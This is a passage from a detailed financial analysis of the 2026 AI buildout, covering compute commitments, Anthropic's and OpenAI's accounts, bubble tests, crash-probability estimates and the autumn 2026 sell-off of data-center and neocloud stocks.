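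Recent prices support Nvidia's side. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Owners of spare chips evidently found customers easily. But in a shortage even outdated chips earn well, because customers can't get better ones. Nobody will know how long these chips can stay profitable until supply catches up with demand.

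### Gartner's estimate of the shortfall

In October 2026, the research firm Gartner estimated that data center owners across the industry would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner expects their revenue to reach at most $3.6 trillion. It concludes that they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by then if they keep spending at the current pace.

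This estimate depends heavily on its deadline. Gartner puts AI capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030*. The $8.5 trillion required by the end of 2030 therefore seems to include the full cost of chips that owners will buy in 2030 and use until 2035.

The annuity formula gives a much lower figure. Suppose spending climbs steadily to just under $2 trillion in 2030, in line with Gartner's totals, and each year's capacity starts earning a year after the money is spent. At 12%, with five-year chips, the owners would need about $3.6 trillion by the end of 2030, including running costs, which is the most Gartner expects them to get. If the capacity started earning after six months instead, more payments would fall before the end of 2030 and the figure would be nearly $4.5 trillion. With three-year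 chips and a one-year delay, it would be about $4.3 trillion.

On an ordinary repayment schedule, there may be little or no shortfall by 2030, but the same owners would need about $1.8 trillion in 2031 alone. In Gartner's forecast, the industry reaches a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, which leaves room for late repayment. Much depends on whether lenders and shareholders would wait that long.

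Gartner's revenue figures are harder to check. Gartner assumes that at most 30% of AI revenue will go toward data centers and chips, but Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. However, many people use Claude inside another company's software. If that company paid half of its revenue to Anthropic, 29% of what its customers pay would reach the owners of the compute, so Gartner's assumption isn't unreasonable.

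It is less clear what total Gartner applies the 30% to. UA.News gives it as $4.4 trillion "by 2030", but 30% of that is only $1.3 trillion. The numbers would fit if $4.4 trillion were the revenue for 2030 alone and the total for the whole period were about $12 trillion. If $4.4 trillion is the total for the whole period, the shortfall is much larger than the headline figure.

One of Gartner's forecasts already looks low. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on renting infrastructure designed for AI in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030, but Anthropic and OpenAI together already spend more than $66 billion a year on compute. Either Gartner's category leaves out much of what the labs rent, or demand has overtaken the forecast. The hyperscalers' combined backlog of orders also suggests strong demand. Citi put it at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year, according to Software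 Strategies Blog. However, much of that backlog depends on the labs finding the money to pay for it.

Neoclouds can't wait until 2032, because they have no other business to support them. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030. Gartner (2026) was more optimistic in June, forecasting that neoclouds would win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Both forecasts could come true if a few survivors absorbed the rest. But 20% of that market is only $53 billion a year, enough to repay and run about four and a half gigawatts at the costs above.

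### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's prospectus contains detailed accounts. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so most of its public figures come from press reports or its executives. The commitments are the least comparable entries in the table. OpenAI's figure is a round number that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in November 2025, and the company's plans have probably changed since.

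| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating result, same quarter | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |
| Revenue left after serving customers, first half of 2026 | 85%, or 66% after partner fees and marketing | Not public |
| Compute commitments | $895 billion, half of it due by the end of 2030 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years |

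Serving models is profitable for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. A 66% margin is probably a better measure of what remains for research and other costs, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and then pays those companies a share.

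Anthropic is close to breaking even overall. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. That loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, excluding those charges and employees' pay in shares, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% a quarter earlier.

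Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of how its business is doing, because about $94 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had promised some investors shares and those shares became more valuable. Anthropic has spent little of the capital it raised. It had taken in $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

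Anthropic's commitments might be the main worry, rather than its past losses. After the first year's $70 billion, about $378 billion more falls due by the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. Compute took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need about $210 billion of revenue a year, compared with annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

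The commitments exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. They also exclude any expensive short-term compute that Anthropic may keep renting until its long-term capacity arrives.

By contrast, many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Customers without long-term contracts could cut their spending in a month, while Anthropic would still owe most of its suppliers for years. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Some of them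 were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers.

OpenAI is in a weaker position because it spends more than two dollars for each dollar it takes in. At the third-quarter rate, it would need over $40 billion a year from investors just to cover its operating losses. OpenAI and Anthropic could both reduce their losses by cutting research, but their later models would be worse.

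### How fast Anthropic is really growing

Whether Anthropic can meet its commitments depends mostly on its growth, and press accounts of it conflict. In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that annualized revenue was doubling about every six weeks. It also reported a rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion, which implies a doubling about every nine weeks.

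The prospectus gives actual quarterly revenue, which grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Doubling every six weeks would have meant growth of about 350% a quarter. At the third-quarter pace, revenue doubles in just over five months.

Third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% from a year earlier, but most of that increase happened before July. Some news stories also contain mistakes. Ekonomist reported that Anthropic spent $14.4 billion on compute in nine months, but that was the increase over the previous year, and the total was $18.8 billion. The Korea Times said Anthropic would spend $518 billion in the coming year, but that sum covered about a decade.

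Growth appears to have stopped slowing, at least for now. Annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. That 14% monthly increase would compound to 48% over a quarter.

The reason for the slowdown matters for repayment. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has. If so, the capacity it has ordered should bring in more revenue as it arrives. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's for a time, in which case extra capacity would not have helped much. There is some evidence for both explanations. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid so much for short-term compute if it had idle machines. But Nolan reported that it also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters through lower prices and discounts.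 Each dollar it spent on compute brought in $1.71, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

Even much slower growth might be enough. If Anthropic's revenue grew 40% a year, it would reach $210 billion in a little under three years, in the second half of 2029. At 20% a year, it would take more than five years, and the larger bills would come due before then.

### How a growing company can lose value

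A company's shares can fall sharply while its revenue is still rising, because the price depends on what investors expect many years ahead. The simplest formula for this is

value = cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The cash flow is for next year, the discount rate is the yearly return investors demand, and the growth rate is how fast they expect the cash flow to grow after that.

A company that will produce $10 billion of cash next year is worth $333 billion at a discount rate of 10% and growth of 7%. If investors come to expect 5% growth, it is worth $200 billion, or 40% less, although its current business hasn't changed. Even if business then turns out better than expected and cash flow is $12 billion, the company is worth only $240 billion. Cash flow would have to be two thirds higher than $10 billion to restore the old value. A rise in the discount rate from 10% to 12%, with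 growth still at 7%, would also cut the value by 40%.

The formula works only if growth stays constant forever and below the discount rate, so it can't value Anthropic directly. A more realistic case is fast growth that ends after some years. Suppose cash flow starts at $10 billion, grows 50% a year for five years and then grows 5% a year. At a 10% discount rate, the company is worth about $1,040 billion. If the fast growth lasts only three years, the company is worth about $550 billion, 47% less, even though its cash flow for the first four years is the same. Investors who changed their minds about how long the fast growth will last could be reacting to very small differences in the latest results.

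*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that something like this happened to Anthropic in October, when some investors cut their valuation of it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after the company shared some of its finances. In the simple formula, with a 10% discount rate, lowering the growth rate from 7% to 6% produces a fall of that size.

It is hard to tell whether the lower price was reasonable. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% a year from October's level to reach that. PitchBook assumed that Anthropic would keep 40% to 50% of revenue after direct costs. Anthropic's actual margin seems to be higher, so it might need less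 revenue. However, $1.5 trillion is more than 50% higher than the valuation PitchBook examined.

A lower valuation means a lab can raise less money for compute. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). If the price had been 25% lower, it would have raised about $20 billion less, or roughly six months of compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

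### Why investors find out late

Investors could avoid some of these risks by waiting for results before they pay for more compute, and Epoch AI argued in an essay on lead times that they will. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next increase.

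The lead time is the period between planning a project and releasing the resulting model to customers. Larger projects have longer lead times because they depend on things that take longer to build.

| Lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
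| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors then wait longer to learn whether each investment has paid off, and compute grows more slowly even if every investment does. At the time of Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035.

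The length of the delay is uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI puts it at eight months per tenfold increase but considers four months plausible. Builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Labs can also keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of existing compute.

So far, investment has not slowed in the way Epoch AI expected. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and Anthropic has signed contracts that run into the 2030s. Perhaps investors don't need to wait for a new data center to open, because they can watch a lab's monthly revenue and assume that more compute will increase it. That is a reasonable way to judge demand, but current revenue measures only what today's capacity earns while capacity is scarce.

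Evidence on whether the largest projects pay off will come much later. If lenders agree in December 2026 to finance a very large data center, it might open between late 2028 and late 2029 and finish its first year of business between late 2029 and late 2030. By then, the lenders will have had to decide on at least one more round of projects without knowing how the first performed. If demand is lower than expected, capacity from both rounds will reach the market together, and the rent on every older chip will fall.

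## Is there an AI bubble, and how likely is a crash?

A bubble is a period in which asset prices stand far above what later earnings justify. Much of what AI companies are expected to earn would come in the 2030s, so nobody can yet check whether today's prices are justified. Anyone who calls them too high is relying on assumptions about future growth and the return investors should demand, and those assumptions may be wrong. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call this the joint-test problem.

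Economists look for indirect signs of a bubble. They compare prices with earnings, test whether prices are growing explosively, check how far companies depend on outside money, and measure how excited investors and journalists have become.

### Prices compared with earnings

The usual measure of a bubble is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, uses a version named after the economist Robert Shiller, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. For the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, the Shiller ratio passed 30 in December 2023 and 40 in November 2025. Its record is 44, set in December 1999. The ratio had risen above 30 only five other times since 1871, and US shares fell by at least 20% after each.

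That record is perfect, but it covers only five cases, three of them since 2017, and it can't be used to predict when a fall would come. In early October 2026 the S&P 500 stood about 64% above its level at the end of 2023. After a 20% fall from there, someone who had ignored the warning would still have been up 31%, before dividends.

By a simpler measure, shares no longer look expensive. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) puts the S&P 500 at 19.5 times the past year's profits at the start of December, in line with its 30-year average. The two ratios differ partly because prices have fallen and partly because profits have grown. If profits have grown 10% a year after inflation, a share that costs 20 times its latest yearly profit costs about 30 times its average yearly profit over the past ten years.

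Neither ratio is clearly right, because nobody knows whether current profits will last. Nvidia's profits come largely from the hyperscalers' capital spending. If that spending turns out to be a mistake, those profits will shrink, and Nvidia's shares will have been more expensive than they looked.

### Tests for explosive growth

Statistical tests look only at how prices move. In their simplest form they fit the equation

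price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, as share prices normally do. If δ is slightly above 1, each rise tends to make the next one bigger, and economists call the growth explosive. They can estimate when an explosive episode began and ended by repeating the calculation as new prices come in.

*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) applied a test of this kind to the daily share prices of 12 companies. Older tests assume that the size of random price changes stays the same, so they can report a bubble when prices have only become more volatile. One older test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 stocks between 2022 and 2026, and in 10 of 11 between 2018 and 2020. When Sarkar and Wells allowed the size of the changes to vary, the counts fell to six for 2022 to 2026 and one for 2018 to 2020.

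They found ongoing bubbles that began in September 2025 for TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and in October 2025 for Alphabet and the memory maker Micron. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, between 2020 and 2026, although the same test detected its late-1990s bubble.

Sarkar and Wells date a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, but the shares didn't crash afterwards, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. In this test, the "end" of a bubble can simply mean that growth stopped accelerating. At the threshold used, the test also flags about one in ten series that contain no bubble, so it should produce roughly one false alarm among 12 stocks. Micron is the only stock whose 95% confidence interval for δ lies entirely above 1.

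A more basic objection is that prices can grow explosively because profits are about to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated stock markets with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years. The standard test, which central banks also use, raised a false alarm in 93% to 100% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%.

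Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They measured how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019, and used that relationship to predict prices from 2020 to 2025. The gap between actual and predicted prices showed no explosive growth. A similar adjustment for the dot-com boom found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000.

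But investment in information technology includes the AI spending that may itself be excessive. In the fitted relationship, 10% more investment raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 23%, so if hyperscalers built far too many data centers, the method would make their shares look undervalued. Between 2020 and 2025, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level the method predicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can push up their technology measures and so hide a bubble. Their result suggests that share prices had not outrun investment by the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether that investment will be profitable, which matters more for AI's funding.

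### Outside money and public mood

Dependence on outside money makes a fall in prices more dangerous, though it doesn't show that prices are too high. According to Bank for International Settlements figures quoted in Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, more than half of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. Many of those investors are also suppliers or customers, so the prices they pay are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would pay.

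The IMF's warnings have grown stronger as AI companies have borrowed more. They are mostly about how far the damage from a fall would spread, rather than how likely one is.

Researchers at Cambridge University and London Business School used language models to read 795,964 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. Their study, *Crying Wolf*, puts the probability that the US stock market was in a bubble at the end of September 2026 as high as 97%, above its figure for the dot-com peak. This is not the probability of a crash by any particular date.

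The press also warns too often. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed about 5.7% of the time. Still, when warnings were unusually intense, the Nasdaq did worse than the S&P 500 over the next one to two years. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* adds that the long slump after the dot-com boom probably skews this finding.

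### A verdict for each part of the industry

Wang and Chen argue that no single test can determine whether there is an AI bubble. They propose combining five kinds of evidence for each part of the industry: how much a company's business depends on AI, what its future cash flow is worth, how its share price has moved, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry.

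| Part of the industry | What supports prices | What could inflate them | Verdict, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Actual sales, high margins, shortages | Customers who order twice during a shortage | Leading companies largely supported |
| Cloud companies | Existing customers, strong finances | Building only to keep up with rivals | Leading companies largely supported |
| Data centers and power | Scarce sites and electricity | Long loans for equipment that ages quickly | Bubble-like in speculative projects |
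| Model developers | Rapid adoption | High compute costs, cheaper rivals, opaque private valuations | Bubble-like where private valuations are high |
| Applications | Useful automation of particular jobs | Thin products built on another company's model | Bubble-like where profits are thin |

Wang and Chen drew on company results, surveys and other people's research rather than running the tests themselves, so their verdicts are informed judgments. Some are also dated. Model developers were hard to assess in May because their accounts were private, but Anthropic has since published its accounts.

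Using statistical tests, Sarkar and Wells found explosive growth mostly in chip companies and Alphabet, even though Wang and Chen consider that part of the industry the best supported. The tests need a long series of market prices, which doesn't exist for the startups and data center projects that look most like bubbles.

### How prices can crash without a mistake

Share prices can also rise and then crash even when investors behave reasonably throughout. In a model published by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in 2009, a new technology starts small, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors can spread the risk and don't demand a high return for taking it. If early results are good, investors expect more from the technology and related share prices rise.

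As the technology succeeds and the whole economy prepares to adopt it, a disappointment would hurt almost everyone at once, and investors can no longer avoid that risk by owning other assets. They demand a higher return, so prices fall even though the technology is doing well.

The formula from the previous section, cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate), gives a rough illustration. Take a company that will produce $10 billion of cash next year.

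| Stage | Discount rate | Expected growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and unproven | 8% | 4% | $250 billion |
| Good early results | 8% | 5% | $333 billion |
| Adoption across the economy | 10% | 5% | $200 billion |

The value rises by a third and then falls by 40%, even though nobody lowers their growth forecast. On a chart this would look just like a bubble. Investors could not have profited from the pattern, because they didn't know which technologies the economy would adopt.

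A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that investors had been foolish or that AI had failed. Wang and Chen think the model fits AI better than an explanation based on mania alone. Investors now find it harder to avoid the financial risk from AI. Storm reports that the seven largest US technology companies' share of the S&P 500 rose from 12.3% in 2015 to 36.9% in October 2025.

The model is weak because almost any rise and fall in share prices seems to fit it. Other evidence would help tell the explanations apart. If AI companies' revenue kept meeting forecasts while their shares fell, a higher discount rate would be the likelier cause. If customers canceled and revenue forecasts collapsed, investors had expected too much. The difference hardly matters to a lab that needs money while prices are down, since it would raise less by selling shares either way.

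### The arguments for and against a bubble

Storm makes one of the most detailed cases that AI is a bubble, and expects it to burst. He argues that customers will not pay enough to justify the more than $5 trillion of data center investment between 2026 and 2030, because Chinese competition will push prices down while the cost of inference grows faster than revenue. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualized revenue. It also cites the consulting firm Bain, which expects AI companies to fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion a year they will need by 2030.

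Anthropic's accounts show that its margin on serving customers has risen sharply, which contradicts the claim about costs for at least one leading lab. Valuations have also fallen relative to sales. The $1.5 trillion that some investors thought Anthropic was worth in October was about 19 times its annualized revenue. Storm's argument about prices has more support, since discounts and price cuts cost Anthropic revenue in the third quarter.

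Storm also worries that companies are borrowing to buy chips that he expects to become obsolete within two or three years. Albergotti (2025), in *AI is in a market of opportunity and uncertainty, not a bubble*, reports a technology executive's reply that you never hear of AI processors being retired. Nobody can settle this question, or Michael Burry's similar claim about depreciation, until the shortage of compute ends.

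Storm also expects building a very large data center to take seven years or more, up from about two, as builders run short of workers, materials and grid connections. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if builders can't deliver, capacity stays scarce and the owners of finished data centers can charge more. Lenders to late projects could still lose heavily, but there would be less of a glut.

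His last argument is that larger models bring diminishing returns and will never be reliable enough for important work. Later events have weakened this argument more than his others. Models kept improving through 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

Perhaps the clearest signs of a bubble are large investments in companies with nothing to sell. Storm points to Safe Superintelligence, which raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation with no product, and Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing one. These deals show that some investors no longer required much evidence. But companies are spending roughly $1 trillion on AI in 2026, so both startups could fail without much effect on total spending.

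The first argument for the spending is that demand is strong. Albergotti wrote in November 2025 that AI companies were selling something customers couldn't get enough of, and that Anthropic expected to be profitable by 2028. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a small loss in the third. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's $75.2 billion of data center revenue in a single quarter, and experiments in which AI made writers and customer support staff more productive.

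Revenue from people and businesses that use AI is better evidence of whether AI investment is profitable than Nvidia's sales or productivity gains. Nvidia's sales come largely from hyperscalers' capital spending, so they show that companies are investing, but not that the investment is profitable. Productivity could rise without AI companies earning much, because competition between them may pass most of the benefit to their customers. However, some of the revenue from users comes from startups that pay with investors' money, and it would stop if their funding did.

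The demand is real, but prices could still be too high. The internet was useful, and its investors still lost fortunes. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the number of paying customers will grow fast enough to fill the data centers that companies have already ordered.

### How likely is a crash?

Estimates range from 4% to over 50%, largely because people mean different things by a crash and give it different amounts of time.

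| What counts as a crash | Time allowed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls below set limits at two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | May 2025 to end of 2026 | About 25% and 4%, from the two sides of a bet |
| Yearly global AI investment falls by at least half | 2023 to 2030 | 5%, from Erich Grunewald |
| "The AI bubble bursts" | October 10 to end of 2026 | 6%, from traders on Polymarket |
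| At least one hyperscaler announces a cut in capital spending | Six months from November 2026 | 52% of fund managers expect it |
| An industry's shares fall 40% after beating the market by 100 percentage points | Two years | 54%, from past cases |
| Nvidia's shares halve | Four years | About 44%, from its own history |

Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, bet Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash. Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if it did, and Ellen would pay $5,000 if it didn't, so the bet was fair if the chance of a crash was one in six. *our bet on whether the ai market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Ellen had earlier guessed, without precise criteria, that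 the chance of a crash within the year was 40%, and he later lowered his estimate for the bet itself to one in eight.

Ellen lost long before the deadline, because by early 2026 both labs had already earned more than the limits for both years. In the comments under *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Abramovitch reported asking for payment. Ellen would have lost even if every AI company's shares had become worthless that summer. He had thought a crash would probably hit investment while most subscribers kept paying, but the criteria barely measured investment. The criterion for Nvidia would have required its data center revenue to fall by about 89% from its early 2026 level.

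Grunewald, who works on AI governance, chose a definition much closer to a funding collapse. He based his 2023 forecast on the fact that AI products were already useful in a way they had not been before earlier collapses in AI funding. But a halving of spending means something different now, because the five hyperscalers have more than doubled their quarterly spending in a year. If they cut it in half, they would still be spending more than they did in late 2025.

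They also rely on borrowing far more than they did in 2023. Long contracts make it less likely that spending will halve, but 5% now looks low. The chance of a funding pause must be higher still, because spending only has to drop below its previous peak, not halve.

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, a 2026 article from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., interpreted the October 10 price as a 94% chance that AI investments would hold up through December. By December 1, an index of chip companies had fallen 45% from its peak. The contract might still pay nothing, depending on how it defines a burst. The article did not give the definition.

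A forecasting question with looser criteria would probably have come close to resolving yes already. One criterion in Mantic's *ai bubble pops in 2026* is a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 within three months that major news organizations blame on an AI bubble. The answer to a question like this depends partly on how journalists describe a fall.

A forecast's deadline matters as much as its wording. If the risk stayed constant, Polymarket's 6% chance over 82 days would imply 24% over a year, or 69% by the end of 2030. The risk surely won't stay constant, but the calculation shows why Polymarket's 6% and Grunewald's 5% are very different forecasts.

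The Bank of America survey asked about spending more directly. From November 6 to 12, 2026, 169 fund managers answered its global questions. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that the share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Storm reports a gap of 20 points a year earlier. Kommersant's *Bank of America* reports that the share expecting a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut rose from 30% to 52% in a month. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*.

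The 52% is the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one, and each of them might think a cut only slightly more likely than not. A cut could also be small, since one company could reduce its budget in a year when the total reached a record. The same managers weren't preparing for disaster, and only 3% expected a recession. They had cut their technology holdings sharply, but managers who held more than the index's share of technology stocks still outnumbered those who held less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October.

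Such surveys have been poor guides to when the market will fall. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reported that in November 2025, 45% of managers called an AI bubble the biggest risk and 53% said AI stocks were already in one. The market peaked almost a year later. In November 2026, after the fall had begun, only 34% named a bubble as the biggest risk. Another 31% chose a credit crisis among AI companies, according to Bernecker Börsenbriefe's *Bank of America* (2026), so some of the worry may have moved from shares to debt.

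The historical odds of a crash in share prices are higher. Robin Greenwood and colleagues, cited by Wang and Chen, studied industries whose shares had risen much faster than the market over two years. They counted a 40% fall within the next two years as a crash. Crashes followed in 19% of cases when the shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 54% at 100 points and 81% at 150 points. Average returns after such rises weren't necessarily bad, because some industries kept climbing. The recent fall in chip shares is already large enough to count as a crash by this definition.

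Nvidia's shares have more than halved at least four times since the company listed in 1999: in 2002, in 2007–08, in 2018 and in 2021–22. That is about once every seven years, which gives the 44% chance of a halving over four years if that rate continues. At the start of December 2026 the shares were nearly 40% below their peak, so a further fall of about 17% would be the fifth halving. But a halving is a poor predictor of AI spending. The last one ended in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

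## Did the market sell-off of autumn 2026 reduce AI spending?

In October 2026 investors began selling the shares and bonds of companies that build and rent out AI data centers. Two months later, neoclouds were finding it much harder to borrow, and OpenAI had raised about half the money it first sought. The largest buyers of chips had barely changed their plans for 2026 and still intended to spend more in 2027. But today's spending mostly follows orders that companies placed a year or more ago, so it would not yet show much of the sell-off's effect.

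### How the sell-off spread

The Nasdaq closed at a record on October 6. Interest rates were rising as a war in Iran pushed up oil prices, and companies that relied on borrowed money suffered first. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that investors lost confidence in CoreWeave within about a week that month, and its bond prices crashed. Bond investors had already been growing nervous. According to Barclays, the extra interest on risky AI debt had risen by more than half in six months.

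Gartner's estimate of possible write-downs added to the worry, as did news that Anthropic's revenue had grown only about 45% in the third quarter. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) mistakenly gives this quarterly growth as growth over a year.

Then the hyperscalers reported their results. On October 21 Meta disclosed that its future spending commitments would rise by $125 billion to $825 billion, and its shares fell 6.1% the next day. A week later Alphabet's shares fell about 12% and Amazon's fell 7%. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* puts the loss in market value at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at almost $900 billion. AI spending did not cause all of that loss, because Alphabet's search business had slowed and Amazon had given a weak holiday forecast.

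The Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record by October 30 and more than 11% below it by November 19, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Shares in companies closer to the data centers fell much further. The neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN lost roughly half their value in a month, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). By December 1 the index of chip companies had fallen 45% from its peak. Some of November's shocks had little to do with AI's profits, including the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and fears of tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

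### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

CoreWeave rents buildings for 15 years or more, fills them with chips and rents the computing power to customers on shorter contracts. If the customers leave, it still owes the rent. Its debt more than doubled in nine months, from $21.4 billion to about $46.8 billion at the end of September, according to the newsletter writer josiahwaters (2026).

On November 25 the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record 13.14% of the insured amount per year. A rough formula turns such a price into a chance of default:

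chance of default ≈ 1 − e^(−yearly price × years ÷ share of the debt lost in a default)

If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, which is the usual assumption, the insurance price implies a 67% chance of default. A model from S&P Global gives 68%. If lenders expect to lose 80%, the same price implies only 56%. The true chance is probably lower than all of these figures, because the price also includes a reward to the insurance sellers for taking the risk.

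CoreWeave could still borrow against a strong customer's contract. josiahwaters cites a $4.5 billion loan that two banks were arranging, secured by chips and a contract with Meta. Operators without such a contract found it harder to borrow. Over the summer, lenders would advance 80% of a chip's value, but by November they wanted to advance only 50% to 60%. An operator with $1 billion of its own money could therefore buy only $2 billion to $2.5 billion of chips instead of $5 billion, even though no lender had refused it.

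Neoclouds have responded by asking customers to pay in advance. Nebius is counting on prepayments for as much as 85% of the $40 billion to $45 billion it plans to spend in 2027. If customers agree, the data centers still get built, but the customers fund them and bear the risk.

Nvidia has also become more careful. It cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in the quarter to October 25, and they now take effect only after a neocloud has found financing and its machines are running. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) treats this as the end of an era. Huang's resignation had made investors worry that Nvidia might scale back its support, but shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN rose by around 10% in overnight trading after the announcement, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue,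 But ‘Disciplined’* reports.

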